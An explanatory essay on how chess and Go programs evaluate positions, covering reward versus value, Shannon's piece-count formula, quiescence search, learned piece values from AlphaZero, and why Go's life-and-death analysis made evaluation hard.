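# Position evaluation in chess and Go, and what it shows about objectives that are hard to write down

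## Reward, value and evaluation in two board games

Chess and Go are two-player board games with no element of chance, in which both players see the whole position and one side's win is the other's loss. Position evaluation means judging how well each side stands during a game. For decades, chess programs did this with formulas that experts wrote by hand, built around a count of the pieces, and in 1997 a program of this kind, Deep Blue, beat the human world champion. Nobody found a formula that worked nearly as well for Go. In October 2015, DeepMind's AlphaGo became the first program to beat a professional Go player on the full board without a handicap. It judged positions partly with a neural network (a function with many adjustable numbers, fitted to examples) that had learned from the results of finished games.

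Chess and Go are a natural place to look for lessons about objectives that are hard to write down. Winning is well defined in Go, so the lesson depends on what exactly Go is missing.

### How each game is won

In *Article 1* of its Laws of Chess, the international chess federation (FIDE) gives each player one objective: to attack the opponent's king so that the opponent has no legal move. This is checkmate, which wins the game at once. The game is a draw if neither player can possibly reach checkmate, or in a few other situations such as stalemate, where the player to move has no legal move but the king is not under attack. The article assigns no points to the pieces, so a player who gives up the queen and delivers checkmate on the next move wins as fully as one who still has every piece.

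In Go the players take turns placing stones, black for one and white for the other, on the intersections of a grid that usually measures 19 by 19. Stones never move once they are down. The aim is to control more of the board than the opponent, counting territory, which means the empty points that a player's stones enclose. (Rule sets differ on what else enters the count.)

A player captures stones by filling their liberties, which are the empty points directly next to them along the lines of the grid. A lone stone in the middle of the board has four liberties, and one in the corner has two. Stones of one colour connected along these lines form a group and share their liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group comes off the board.

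Some groups cannot be captured. If a white group encloses a single empty point, called an eye, Black can fill all the liberties around the outside and then capture the group by playing into the eye, its last liberty. But if the group has two separate eyes, a black stone in either one would have no liberties and would capture nothing, because the other eye is still open. Black would have to fill both at once and gets only one stone a turn. A group with two eyes, or with a sure way of making them, is alive. A group that can neither make two eyes nor connect to a living group is normally dead, though its stones can stay on the board for a hundred moves and look no different from living ones.

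This affects how games of Go end. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Eric Jang*, Jang, a robotics researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo, describes how people finish a game. Each player declares it over, and the two agree on whose stones are whose or, if they can't agree, play on. Programs use the stricter Tromp–Taylor rules, which let a computer score the final board without anyone's agreement.

### From the result to the value of a position

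Reinforcement learning trains a program by having it try actions and adjust itself to maximize the total of a numerical signal, the reward. In chess, this signal has a short definition. *Diversifying AI* (2023), a study of creative play in chess programs, uses 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Eliot Slater's *Statistics for the Chess Computer and the Factor of Mobility* (1950) already used the same three numbers, from White's side. The usual symbol for this final result, the outcome, is z.

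To say what a position is worth before the end, one has to say how the game will go on from there. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, the article that introduced AlphaGo, do this with a policy, written p(a | s): a rule that gives the probability of each legal move a in a position s. The value of the position under that policy is then the average outcome when both players choose their moves by it:

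v(s) = E[z | s], with both sides following p to the end.

E stands for the expected value, the average over all the ways the game might go. If the side to move wins six games out of ten from a position and loses four, the position's value is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2. A chess position that leads to two wins and eight draws in ten games also has value 0.2, so you can't tell from the value how sharp a position is. The scale is also a convention. *Learning to Evaluate Go Positions Via Temporal Difference Methods* (2001) sets the reward to 1 if the program wins and to 0 otherwise. On that scale the six-in-ten position has value 0.6, which is the probability of winning.

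The figure depends on the players as much as on the board. If a forced win exists but is thirty moves long, two beginners may never find it, and the value under their way of playing could well be 0.2, or negative. Perfect players would find it every time. The value under perfect play, written v\*(s), has its own definition, which works backwards from the end of the game. In a finished position v\* is just z. In any earlier position it is the best the player to move can get:

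v\*(s) = the largest value of −v\*(s′), over all positions s′ that one legal move can reach.

The minus sign is there because s′ is valued from the side of the opponent, who moves next, and what is good for the opponent is bad for the player who just moved.

Since each step only picks among values already settled further down, v\* is always 1, 0 or −1. Hsu (2022), in a set of lecture slides titled *Shannon's 1950 chess paper*, retells how a game between two unlimited intellects would go. They draw colours, look at the pieces for a moment, and then one of them resigns or offers a draw. The draw is the likelier ending, since perfect play from the starting position is commonly believed, though not proved, to lead to one.

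### Where the search stops

Nobody can compute v\* for the opening position of either game. Silver and colleagues estimate that chess has about 35 legal moves per position and 80 moves per game, counting each side's moves separately, and Go has more of both. In chess, looking two moves ahead, one by each side, means considering about 1,200 positions, and looking eight moves ahead means considering more than two trillion. Stockfish, a leading chess program, examined about 70 million positions a second in a 2017 comparison. At that speed, an unpruned search of eight moves would take around nine hours, and about seventy moves of the game would remain. Real programs skip most lines of play, but they still don't search from the opening to the end of the game.

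Search, which means looking ahead through possible moves and replies before choosing a move, therefore has to stop partway through the game. Chess Programming Wiki's *Evaluation* explains that a program able to search every line to the end would need only the scores −1, 0 and 1, for a loss, draw and win. Programs can't do this, so they have to approximate. An evaluation function is any procedure that takes a position and returns such an approximation. Shannon (1950) proposed a formula for one in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*.

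In a small example of the approximation, a program has two moves, A and B, and the opponent has two replies to each. The search stops after the reply, and an evaluation function scores the four resulting positions from the program's side.

| Program's move | Opponent's reply | Estimated value for the program |
|---|---|---|
| A | first reply | +0.8 |
| A | second reply | −0.3 |
| B | first reply | +0.1 |
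| B | second reply | +0.2 |

If the opponent always picks the reply that is worst for the program, A is worth −0.3 and B is worth +0.1. The program therefore plays B, even though one of the replies to A has the highest value in the table. Choosing moves this way is called minimax.

Suppose the −0.3 was wrong and the position's true value is +0.5. Then A was worth +0.5 and the program rejected the better move, even though it reasoned correctly from the four numbers. Only a deeper search or a better evaluation function would have helped.

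Suppose next that the program has no evaluation function and uses only the reward. None of the four games is over, so the reward in every row is 0, A and B tie, and the program might as well choose between them at random. If one of the replies had been checkmate, its row would have shown the exact outcome and needed no estimate. In both chess and Go, the reward doesn't distinguish between positions until the game ends. A reward of 0 in mid-game means only that the game is unfinished, unlike a value of 0, which means that the chances are balanced.

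An evaluation function for a search like this has to put positions in roughly the right order, because the program only compares them. It doesn't have to be on the same scale as z. Chess programs traditionally score in pawns, so +1 means an advantage worth about one pawn, which is far from a certain win.

### Which moves deserve the credit

A value estimate can help a program learn from a finished game as well as choose a move. The difficulty in learning is credit assignment, which means working out which of the earlier decisions caused the result. A Go game may have 150 moves or more but yields only one number. In one stage of AlphaGo's training, Silver and colleagues had a policy network play complete games against earlier versions of itself. After each game, they adjusted the network to make every move it had played more likely if it had won and less likely if it had lost. A blunder in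 a game that the program won was therefore reinforced as much as the move that won it. These errors tend to average out because blunders occur more often in losses, but the program has to play a very large number of games to learn that one particular move was bad.

With a good estimate of value, we can place blame much more precisely, on individual moves. If a player's position was worth +0.2 before a move and −0.5 after it, both from that player's side, the move lowered the value by about 0.7, regardless of who won the game. With perfect-play values, this measure is exact. A player's own move can preserve or lower v\* but never raise it, so every drop is a mistake.

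### An equally explicit reward

The rewards in chess and Go do not differ in any way that matters here. Silver and colleagues' article on AlphaGo defines chess, checkers, othello, backgammon and Go within a single mathematical scheme, and for the games without dice it sets the reward to zero at every step except the last. The later program AlphaZero used the same scheme in practice. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) trained separate copies of it on chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). Each copy learned by self-play (games against itself), and the rules determined the outcome, z, at the end of each game.

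AlphaZero was given no piece values for chess. It had the rules, a search procedure and the results of about 44 million games it played against itself. Stockfish, its opponent in that study, evaluated positions with a long list of hand-made features, starting with material, the weighted count of each side's remaining pieces. AlphaZero lost none of their 100 match games. Material helps predict who will win, but AlphaZero had enough computing power to do without it. Material is not part of the reward in chess, because if it were, a program trained without it should have been playing a different game.

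The end of a Go game is somewhat less clear-cut than checkmate, since human players have to agree on which stones are dead. A beginner can look at a finished Go board and not know who has won, which rarely happens with checkmate. But players who disagree can settle the matter by playing on, and under Tromp–Taylor rules a short program can count the score. AlphaZero's chess games also needed a practical rule, which was that any game exceeding a maximum length counted as a draw.

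The main difference lies earlier in the game. A machine-learning lecture from the University of Toronto lists among the difficulties of Go that it is hard to tell who is winning before the endgame, and that Go has no good equivalent to counting pieces, which is a good rule of thumb in chess. Anyone who knows what the chess pieces are worth can usually tell who is winning by seeing, for example, that White is a rook ahead. In Go, the stones are all alike, and the number of them on the board is a poor guide to who is ahead.

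The reward in Go is as explicit as the one in chess, but there is no way to estimate a Go position's value with little computation before the game ends. The claim that "Go has no reward structure" confuses reward with value.

### No guide along the way, or no definable end

The confusion would be harmless if it stayed inside board games. Outside them it merges two problems that call for different remedies.

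In one kind of task, the final result is well defined but there is no guide along the way. Go is the standard example. Tasks outside games can have the same problem. The Dwarkesh Podcast's introduction to the Jang interview describes a language model that produces more than 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) on the way to a correct answer. The difficulty in training is to work out which tokens contributed to that answer. Somebody can check the final answer, but there is no estimate for the unfinished work, and a program can learn to make one. Researchers collect finished games, label each position with the z of its game, and fit a function that predicts z from the position. They can test the function by comparing its predictions with the results of games that were not used to fit it.

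In the other case, nobody can write down a rule for scoring the final result. Suppose the task is to give a friend good advice about whether to change careers. Even years after the friend decides, there is still no procedure that takes in everything that happened and returns +1 or −1. Two sensible people who know all the facts may disagree about whether the advice was good, and they can't settle the disagreement by playing on, as they could in a board game.

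Learned evaluation does not by itself solve the problem of an objective that is hard to write down. The value of a position s is E[z | s], the average final result z of games continued from s, so without z there is nothing to average or to fit a function to. A substitute can take the place of z, such as a proxy (a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that is wanted) or the score from a reward model, which is a model trained on human or AI judgements of finished work. The learned function may then predict the substitute very accurately, but that accuracy is not evidence that the substitute was a good one.

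Taking more measurements along the way does not help when nobody can define the goal. A school has weekly marks and daily attendance figures, far more running information than a Go player ever gets, but no formula for whether it has educated a child well. For a given task, it therefore helps to ask first whether a fixed procedure could score the finished work, and then whether a quick method could score it halfway.

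## Why counting pieces works in chess

Chess players can quickly score an unfinished game by adding up the values of each side's pieces. Players worked out these values, which aren't in the rules, from experience. Beginners' books give a pawn 1 point, a knight or a bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9. They leave out the king, because a player who loses it has lost the game.

Experts disagree about the exact values of the pieces, and they can do so because the rules of chess don't set them. The Chess Variant Pages' *About the Values of Chess Pieces* lists the values of the master Rudolf Spielmann, who put the rook at 4.5 and the queen at 8.5, and those of several chess programs, which put knights and bishops at 3.3 and the queen at 9.5. Shannon described maxims like these as generalizations from a great many games, with only "a kind of statistical validity", and thought that a counterexample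 to any of them could probably be found.

### Shannon's formula

Shannon combined several of the maxims into one evaluation function:

f = 200ΔK + 9ΔQ + 5ΔR + 3(ΔB + ΔN) + ΔP − 0.5(ΔD + ΔS + ΔI) + 0.1ΔM + …

The result is the position's score from White's side. Δ means White's number minus Black's, so ΔQ is +1 if White has a queen and Black has none. K, Q, R, B, N and P stand for kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns. D counts doubled pawns, which stand one behind the other on a file. S counts backward pawns, which are behind the friendly pawns on neighbouring files and can't safely advance. I counts isolated pawns, which have no friendly pawn on either neighbouring file. M is mobility, the number of legal moves. The dots stand for further terms, such as bonuses for rooks on open files and for attacks on the squares around the enemy king.

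Both sides have a king throughout a real game, so the first term is normally zero. Shannon included it to make checkmate outweigh everything else, and any large enough number would have worked instead of 200. The coefficients 0.5 and 0.1 were his rough estimates.

Suppose White has a rook where Black has a knight and a pawn, and the two sides are otherwise equal. Then f = 5 − 3 − 1 = +1, an advantage of about one pawn for White. Now suppose one of White's pawns is isolated, none of Black's are, and White has 28 legal moves to Black's 34. The isolated pawn lowers the score by 0.5 and the six fewer legal moves lower it by 0.6. The score is now −0.1, which is roughly level, although White's material lead hasn't changed.

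Some games have a formula that correctly evaluates every position. In Nim, players take turns removing matches from piles, and whoever takes the last match wins. If you write the size of each pile in binary, one above another, and every column contains an even number of ones, the player to move loses against correct play. Piles of 1, 2 and 3, for example, give 01, 10 and 11, with two ones in each column. A program with this formula doesn't need to search. Shannon thought that chess would probably never have such a formula, because its rules are too arbitrary and complicated.

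His approximate formula also gives a much wider range of values than the exact win, draw or loss. This is useful when players make mistakes. Under perfect play, an extra queen and an extra pawn may both be enough to win, but winning with the extra queen is far easier.

### Why a lead in pieces lasts

A program that looks six moves ahead can calculate what happens within those moves, but it needs an evaluation function to estimate what will matter afterward. Shannon therefore wanted the function to measure advantages likely to outlast the lines the program could calculate.

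Material meets this requirement well because captures in chess are permanent. A player who is a rook down can restore the balance only by capturing material in return or by promoting a pawn, which means moving it to the far end of the board and exchanging it for a stronger piece. A material advantage therefore usually lasts much longer than an attack, which can fade in three moves.

Captures are less final in shogi than in chess, because a player can later put a captured piece back on almost any square as their own. Igami (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence as Structural Estimation*, gives this rule as one reason shogi was harder for programs than chess. Many shogi pieces also move only one square at a time, so their exact location matters more. A chess rook can often cross the board in one move, so just knowing that a player has one is more informative.

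Extra pieces also become easier to use as the board empties. Suppose White has two rooks and Black has one, with everything else equal. If they exchange a pair of rooks, the difference is still 5 points, but White now has the only rook on the board. If they exchange everything else too, White has a king and rook against a lone king, which is a forced win. Shannon mentions a machine from 1914, built by the Spanish engineer Torres y Quevedo, that could deliver this checkmate against any defence.

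A lead of one pawn (+1) is often enough to win as well, because the pawn may become a queen. But a king and a knight can't force checkmate against a lone king, so that ending is a draw even though the count is +3. The count is a good guide mainly because most positions still have enough pieces or pawns on the board to make the lead useful.

### Waiting for the captures to finish

The count can be badly wrong in the middle of an exchange. If White has just captured Black's queen and Black is about to capture White's in return, the formula gives White +9, but the score returns to zero one move later.

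*Giraffe* (Lai, 2015), a master's thesis about a chess program that learned its own evaluation, describes a case in which counting pieces where the search stops leads to a terrible move. The program's search stops just after its queen has taken a pawn, so it appears to have gained 1 point. But another pawn was defending the first one, and the opponent takes the queen on the next move, leaving the program down 8 points. Searching one move deeper would fix this case, but the same problem, which programmers call the horizon effect, would arise with captures at the new last move.

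Shannon's remedy was to keep searching until the position became stable. He proposed a second function, g(P), that equals 1 if a less valuable piece attacks a more valuable one, if a piece has more attackers than defenders, or if a player can give check on a square that the opponent controls. Otherwise it equals 0. The program would follow each line for at least two moves, then continue until g reached 0 or the line was about ten moves long.

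Later programs use a similar method called quiescence search. When the ordinary search reaches its limit, the program keeps examining captures and perhaps a few other forcing moves. Either player may decline to capture, in which case the program uses the score as it stands. In Lai's example, this extra search finds the capture of the queen and returns −8 instead of +1.

The extra search usually ends quickly, since each capture leaves fewer pieces to take. Lai reports that programmers agree that it should include captures of more valuable pieces but disagree about checks, promotions and other captures. Including more kinds of moves prevents some errors but leaves less time for the ordinary search.

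### Where the count fails

The material count can be misleading even in a quiet position. Suppose White has a bishop and a pawn on the edge of the board against a bare king, and the bishop can't control the square where the pawn would promote. If Black's king reaches that corner, White can't drive it out, and the game is a draw even though the material count is +4. Quiescence search doesn't help, because there are no captures to examine.

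Chess players call a defence like this a fortress, a position that the weaker side sets up and the stronger side can't break. Fortresses remained a problem long after programs stopped relying on hand-written formulas. The Stockfish team listed better evaluation of fortresses among the improvements in version 18 and credited it to changes in the program's search.

Sacrifices cause the opposite error. A player may give up a queen to start an attack that ends in checkmate, but the piece count drops immediately. Shannon expected programs to make such sacrifices readily if they could calculate the whole sequence. But when checkmate lies just beyond the search limit, the program finds only that it is 9 points behind and chooses another move. Including captures in a program's reward would cause a different problem, because even a checkmate it could calculate would have to compete with the reward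 for captures. The search limit also affects defence, as a program may take an undefended pawn because the opponent's winning threat appears two moves after the search ends.

The other hand-written terms can fail too. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues, 2020) quotes the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, who recalls an ending from the Berlin Defence that programs in the 1990s scored at about +1 for White. He disagreed, and used the opening successfully in his 2000 world championship match against Garry Kasparov. Modern programs score most of the resulting positions as equal. Material is level in the usual version of this ending, so the older programs must have given too much weight to something else, such as the position of Black's king.

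Even so, material and search together are enough to make a fairly strong player. Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver, in *KnightCap*, tested this by setting every term in their program's evaluation to zero except the piece values, which were 1 for a pawn, 4 for a knight or bishop, 6 for a rook and 12 for a queen. After 25 fast games on an internet chess server, the program was rated about 1650, the level of a solid club player. It made no short-term tactical errors, but its evaluation ignored where the pieces stood.

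Baxter and colleagues then let the program adjust its evaluation by temporal-difference learning, which moves the estimate for one position towards the estimate for a later one. The program's rating rose to 2150, the level of a human master, after 308 games in three days. Under the usual rating formula, a player should score about 95% against an opponent rated 500 points lower. The gain roughly indicates how much a pure piece count leaves out, although the learning could also change the piece values.

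### Recovering the values from results

If piece values are a statistical regularity, we should be able to find them without asking a chess player. *Statistics for the Chess Computer and the Factor of Mobility* proposed something close to this in 1950, a weighted sum of a few features with weights calculated from positions whose value was already known. Game results can supply the same information.

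One suitable method is logistic regression, which fits a probability to a weighted sum. For each position, let d be the difference between the two sides' numbers of a given piece, and let w be the unknown weight of that piece. The model is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s = w_P d_P + w_N d_N + w_B d_B + w_R d_R + w_Q d_Q.

Here p is the probability that the first side wins, leaving draws aside. The sum s is the logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). The fitted weights are the ones that make the observed results most probable. Dividing every weight by the pawn's weight puts them on the familiar scale, on which a pawn is worth 1.

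The following invented example uses 300 positions from different games, none of which ended in a draw. In each position, one side is ahead by exactly one piece.

| Extra piece | Games won out of 100 | Logarithm of the odds | Value in pawns |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pawn | 60 | 0.41 | 1.0 |
| Knight | 77 | 1.21 | 3.0 |
| Rook | 88 | 1.99 | 4.9 |

The values come out close to 1, 3 and 5, although the calculation used only wins and losses. For a rook against a knight and a pawn, the sum is 1.99 − 1.21 − 0.41 = 0.37, which gives the side with the rook a predicted winning probability of about 59%. That is close to the 60% for being one pawn ahead, which agrees with Shannon's +1.

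Real positions differ in many ways at once, so a computer has to find the weights that best fit all of them together. Those weights also depend on who played the games. Strong players rarely lose a pawn for nothing, so the side that is a pawn behind may have a better position in return. A regression on piece counts alone will then underestimate how much a pawn is worth when everything else is equal.

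Researchers have recovered piece values by related methods. Beal and Smith (1997) had a program learn them by combining temporal-difference learning with search, and found that the learned values performed at least as well as those in elementary chess books. According to Baxter and colleagues, the learning took fewer than 2,000 games of self-play. Beal and Smith later had a program learn separate values for pieces on different squares, starting from zero.

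Tomašev and colleagues derived piece values from AlphaZero, which had learned chess without being given any. They took 10,000 fast games that AlphaZero had played against itself and predicted each result from the piece differences alone. Their method was close to logistic regression, but it used the tanh function and chose the weights that minimized the squared difference between the prediction and the result. Tanh has the same S-shape as the logistic curve but runs from −1 to 1, so draws could count as 0.

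They also trained AlphaZero on modified versions of chess and repeated the calculation. In torpedo chess, pawns can advance two squares at a time from anywhere on the board. In pawn-sideways chess, pawns can move one square sideways in addition to their normal moves. The table shows the results alongside the traditional scale and one published by Larry Kaufman in 1999. All values are in pawns, and the last column compares a rook with a knight and a pawn.

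| Source of the values | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen | Rook − knight − pawn |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Beginners' books | 3 | 3 | 5 | 9 | +1.00 |
| Kaufman | 3.25 | 3.25 | 5 | 9.75 | +0.75 |
| Tomašev and colleagues, normal chess | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.5 | +1.58 |
| Torpedo chess | 2.25 | 2.46 | 3.58 | 7.12 | +0.33 |
| Pawn-sideways chess | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.99 | 5.92 | +0.19 |

The values for normal chess are close to the traditional ones and differ most for the rook. Tomašev and colleagues caution against treating them as a gold standard, because AlphaZero's games are longer than human games and don't cover the full variety of human play. Still, the traditional scale can't be just a habit passed down among human players, because much the same values appear in the games of a program that was never given it.

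In a version of chess where pawns can also move sideways, a knight is worth about two pawns instead of about three, even though the board, the starting pieces and checkmate are the same. A more mobile pawn is worth more, so every other piece is worth fewer pawns. The values depend on how the pieces move and how that affects the chances of winning.

### From hand-written formulas to a trained network

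Deep Blue used a much larger version of Shannon's idea. By Igami's account, its evaluation function was still a weighted sum, but with 8,150 adjustable numbers. Chess experts and IBM's engineers set these by hand, with advice from several grandmasters, and adjusted them until the program played well enough. In *Deep Blue*, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) attribute the program's success partly to its evaluation function, but also to its specialized chess chip, its many processors working in parallel and its emphasis on searching important lines more deeply. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second.

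Simple sums are quick to compute, which helps explain why programmers preferred them for so long. Every extra calculation in the evaluation reduces the number of positions a program can search in a given time. Baxter and colleagues considered neural networks too slow for this reason, and observed that most chess programs used weighted sums.

By 2015, Stockfish's hand-written evaluation had become elaborate. Lai describes nine groups of terms, including king safety, threats against undefended pieces and a bonus for having both bishops. Its structure still resembled Shannon's formula. Cafiero (2026), in *Chess*, reproduces code from Stockfish's old evaluation for the middle of the game, which adds up eleven terms, nine of which subtract one side's score from the other's.

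Lai's program, Giraffe, replaced most of this expert knowledge with a neural network trained through self-play. Lai found that its evaluation function performed about as well as those of the leading programs, which contained thousands of lines of hand-written rules. A second network helped choose which moves to search, and with it Giraffe played at roughly the level of an International Master, the title below grandmaster. This was impressive for a learned evaluation, but the best programs were already far stronger than any human.

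In 2020, Stockfish adopted a neural network designed to run fast enough for deep search. Most chess moves change only one or two pieces, so the program can update part of the previous calculation instead of starting again. Stockfish kept its hand-written evaluation alongside the network until version 16.1, released in 2024.

The training data came partly from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that learns from self-play, as AlphaZero did. For Stockfish 14, the developers combined billions of positions evaluated by Leela with billions evaluated by Stockfish. Stockfish 19, the newest release as of September 2026, uses a network trained on hundreds of billions of positions, all of which the developers rescored with a strong Leela network. Stockfish's network therefore learns from another network's estimates, and that network learned to make them from the results of its own games.

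## Why no simple count works in Go

Counting stones doesn't work in Go, partly because the players take turns. Unless somebody passes, Black has put down either as many stones as White or one more, so any larger difference on the board comes from captures. A player can be far ahead without capturing anything, or can give up five stones in return for a whole side of the board. Weighting the stones wouldn't help either, because they are all alike.

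### What a stone is worth

A stone's value depends on whether its group lives. This is easiest to see under area scoring, a common way of counting a finished game. Each player gets one point for every living stone and one for every empty point those stones surround.

Suppose eight black stones at the edge of the board enclose four empty points in a row, and White has surrounded the stones from outside. The group is alive, because if White plays on one of the two middle points, Black plays on the other and has two eyes. Black scores 8 + 4 = 12 points.

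Suppose instead that the eight stones enclose a two-by-two square against the edge. Black can't make two eyes in that space, even by moving first, so the group is dead and all 12 points belong to White. Both groups have eight stones and four empty points, but the first is worth +12 to Black and the second −12.

The same 24-point swing can happen to a single group. If the square group can still connect to a living black group nearby, it is alive and worth 12 points to Black. Once White plays a stone that cuts the connection, the group is worth 12 points to White. In chess, a change this large usually involves a capture, which immediately changes the piece count, but here all eight stones are still on the board.

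### Is the size of the tree to blame?

The usual explanation for why Go was so hard for computers is the number of possible moves. ITPro's "A definitive preview of the AI era", written for the tenth anniversary of AlphaGo's match against the champion Lee Sedol, gives figures of about 250 moves per turn in Go and 35 in chess.

In *Computer Go* (2001), Bouzy and Cazenave, who had both written Go programs, checked this explanation against other games. They compared the games by the number of positions that can arise and by the number of positions in the smallest tree of moves and replies that would solve the game. The table gives both numbers as powers of ten, so 50 means 10^50.

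| Game | Positions | Game tree | Best programs in 2001 |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Checkers | 17 | 32 | Stronger than any human |
| Othello | 30 | 58 | Stronger than any human |
| Go, 9×9 board | 40 | 85 | Far weaker than strong humans |
| Chess | 50 | 123 | At least equal to the best human |
| Go-moku, 15×15 board | 100 | 80 | Game solved |
| Go, 19×19 board | 160 | 400 | Far weaker than strong humans |

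The usual explanation, that programs do worse as games get larger, fits every row of the table except 9×9 Go and go-moku. Go on a 9×9 board is smaller than chess by both measures, with a game tree smaller by a factor of 10^38, yet programs were still weak at it. Go-moku, in which players try to get five stones in a row, has vastly more positions than chess, yet researchers had solved it. It is a weaker counterexample because its game tree is smaller than that of 9×9 Go. Bouzy and Cazenave concluded that 9×9 Go is difficult because its positions are hard to evaluate.

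Bouzy and Cazenave rejected one possible reply, that people had simply put less work into 9×9 Go than into chess, but they offered little evidence against it. They also acknowledged that there were too few 9×9 competitions to tell which program was best.

Programs face more legal moves per turn in 9×9 Go than in chess, but this shortens their search by only one move, which wouldn't turn a world-class program into a weak one. The number of moves per turn matters more here than the size of the whole tree, because a program searches only the first few moves. By Bouzy and Cazenave's figures, people finish a 9×9 game in about 60 moves. Leaving captures aside, that means an average of roughly 51 empty points to choose from, compared with 35 moves in chess. A computer fast enough to examine every line of eight moves in chess could therefore examine every line of seven in 9×9 Go.

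*AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026), a post by a teacher of reinforcement learning at Cornell, argues instead that from a technical perspective "the only problem with Go is scale". A game of Go has about 150 moves with about 250 choices at each, so its game tree has roughly 10^360 positions, more than 10^200 times as many as the tree for chess.

Unlimited search would make evaluation unnecessary in Go, as Dean says, and also in chess. But chess is too large to search to the end as well. Its tree has about 10^123 positions, and Dean puts the number of atoms in the observable universe at about 10^80. The size of the tree explains why both games need an evaluation function, but not why a good one was easy to write only for chess. In Dean's account of AlphaGo, one of the two things the program learned was a function for scoring the positions its search reached.

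Bouzy and Cazenave also mention that a very simple program, which judged positions by playing random games from them, had beaten much more complex programs on the 9×9 board. This comes close to an experiment because the tree was the same size for all of them, so the advantage must have come from how the program judged positions. Board size also matters, since later programs of this kind became strong on the small board before they did on the full one. A full board has more groups to judge, and search has less chance of correcting a bad judgement. But size does not easily explain why programs were weak even on 9×9 boards, while evaluation explains it well.

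### Waiting until every point is settled

Chess programmers who wanted to try their methods on Go used to ask Go programmers for the game's evaluation function, Bouzy and Cazenave write, and were surprised that nobody could give them a simple one. The function that a newcomer thinks of first, which they call the concrete evaluation, looks only at the points of the board and their neighbours:

- +1 for each black stone, and for each empty point whose neighbours are all black
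- −1 for each white stone, and for each empty point whose neighbours are all white
- 0 for every other point

The program adds these numbers up almost instantly, and the answer is correct if both sides have played on until nobody can dispute any point. By then the players have removed every dead stone and filled every large territory, except for the eyes that keep the groups alive.

Before that stage, the count can be badly wrong. The eight stones around the two-by-two square count as +8 for Black, although they are dead and should count as −8. A lone white stone in Black's territory that cannot survive counts for White, and it also stops the adjacent empty points from counting for Black. Human players would see that the whole area is Black's and stop the game there.

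A program could in principle search until it reached positions where the concrete evaluation works. To estimate how many moves this would take, Bouzy and Cazenave had a program play against itself using this evaluation. It took about 720 moves to settle every point on a 19×19 board, where people usually stop at around 250. On a 9×9 board, it took about 160 moves, while people usually stop at around 60. The program's games lasted about two moves for every point on the board, which is possible because each capture clears space for more stones. No search can look nearly that far ahead, so Go programs needed an evaluation that worked on unfinished positions.

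### How Indigo judged a position

Bouzy's program, Indigo, used what he and Cazenave call a conceptual evaluation. They built it by studying how human players talk about positions and turning the players' concepts into calculations.

Indigo starts by working out which stones belong together. The rules connect only stones that are next to each other along the lines, but players also treat two separate chains as one if the opponent can't keep them apart. Suppose two black chains share two liberties. If White plays on one liberty, Black plays on the other and joins the chains. Indigo checks such connections with two small searches, one with Black moving first and one with White moving first. If Black can connect the chains in both, the program treats them as one group. If the result depends on who moves first, the connection is still unsettled.

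Indigo can also group stones by the area they occupy, using operations from image processing that expand a shape and then shrink it. This is quicker than grouping them by connection and closer to how a human sees the board, but it is accurate only in quiet positions. Finding connections takes time-consuming searches, and a program that relies on them may connect everything it can before doing anything else. Programmers hadn't agreed on which definition of a group was better.

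Next, the program estimates how many eyes each group can make in the space it encloses. For one to three empty points, the number depends on the boundary and on any enemy stones inside. For four to about six, the shape matters too, as it did in the example with the row and the square. Larger spaces usually provide at least two eyes. To save time, some programs measured the length of the space's boundary. They assumed at most one eye if the length was under 6 and at least two if it was over 10. The row and the square both fall in between, so this shortcut can't tell the living group from the dead one.

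A group without two eyes may still survive by capturing one of the enemy groups around it. Indigo therefore compares each weak group with its weak opponents, mainly by counting liberties. If a black group and a white group each have four liberties and neither has enough eyes, whichever side moves first may capture the other's group. The program then leaves the status of both groups undecided.

Indigo classifies a group as dead only if it has too few eyes, too little open space around it, no friendly group to connect to, and no enemy group it could beat or fight on even terms. The test is strict because a mistake can change the score so much. Wrongly classifying the twelve-point group in the example as dead would change the score by 24.

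When the program finds a dead group, it changes the colour of the group's stones and merges them with the enemy groups around them. Bouzy and Cazenave call these steps inversion and aggregation. The program then re-evaluates the whole board, because one death can change the status of neighbouring groups. A white group that had only one eye may now gain the space occupied by the dead black stones, which could be enough to keep it alive. A second black group that could survive only by capturing those white stones may then be dead as well. The program repeats this until it finds no more dead groups, and only then adds up the board, counting +1 for each point that belongs to Black and −1 for each that belongs to White.

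The last step is the same simple sum as in the concrete evaluation. Almost all the work goes into deciding whose points they are.

### Searches inside the evaluation

In Go, the search calls the evaluation function, as in chess, but the evaluation function also has to run its own searches. Whether two chains connect or a group can make two eyes depends on how both sides play from there, and a program can't reliably determine this from the current position alone.

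These searches are much smaller than a search of the whole game. Each one covers part of the board and has a definite goal, such as connecting two chains, so it needs only three possible results: the goal can be achieved, it can't, or the search was inconclusive. Many Faces of Go, a commercial program by David Fotland, had separate searches for capturing stones, connecting them, making an eye and killing a group, and it recorded how reliable each result was.

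The computation still adds up. In one example from Bouzy and Cazenave, proving that two stones connect takes a tree of 31 positions with simple rules for choosing moves, or 7 with better ones. Suppose a board has 40 possible connections and the program searches each of them twice using the better rules. It examines 40 × 2 × 7 = 560 positions before it starts on the eyes. If it also looks two moves ahead on the full board, with 250 choices for each move, it has 62,500 positions to evaluate, which brings the total to 35 million. In chess, a program can update its piece count after a capture with one subtraction.

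Go programs therefore looked at very few moves. Handtalk, one of the strongest programs of the 1990s, considered about four moves across the whole board and did little searching. Go4++ tried about 40, evaluated the position after each and played the move that scored highest. The earliest programs had avoided full evaluation. They ranked candidate moves by written rules, such as saving a group in danger, and played the move with the highest priority.

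Small searches also treat each part of the board as independent, and more computing power doesn't fix this. *Counting the Score*, Müller's 2002 article about his program Explorer, shows a position with two corners that both belong to White. The black stones trapped in each corner can neither live nor escape. But Black has a move in between that threatens to rescue both groups, and White can stop only one of the rescues, so the total is wrong even though each local search gives the right answer for its own corner.

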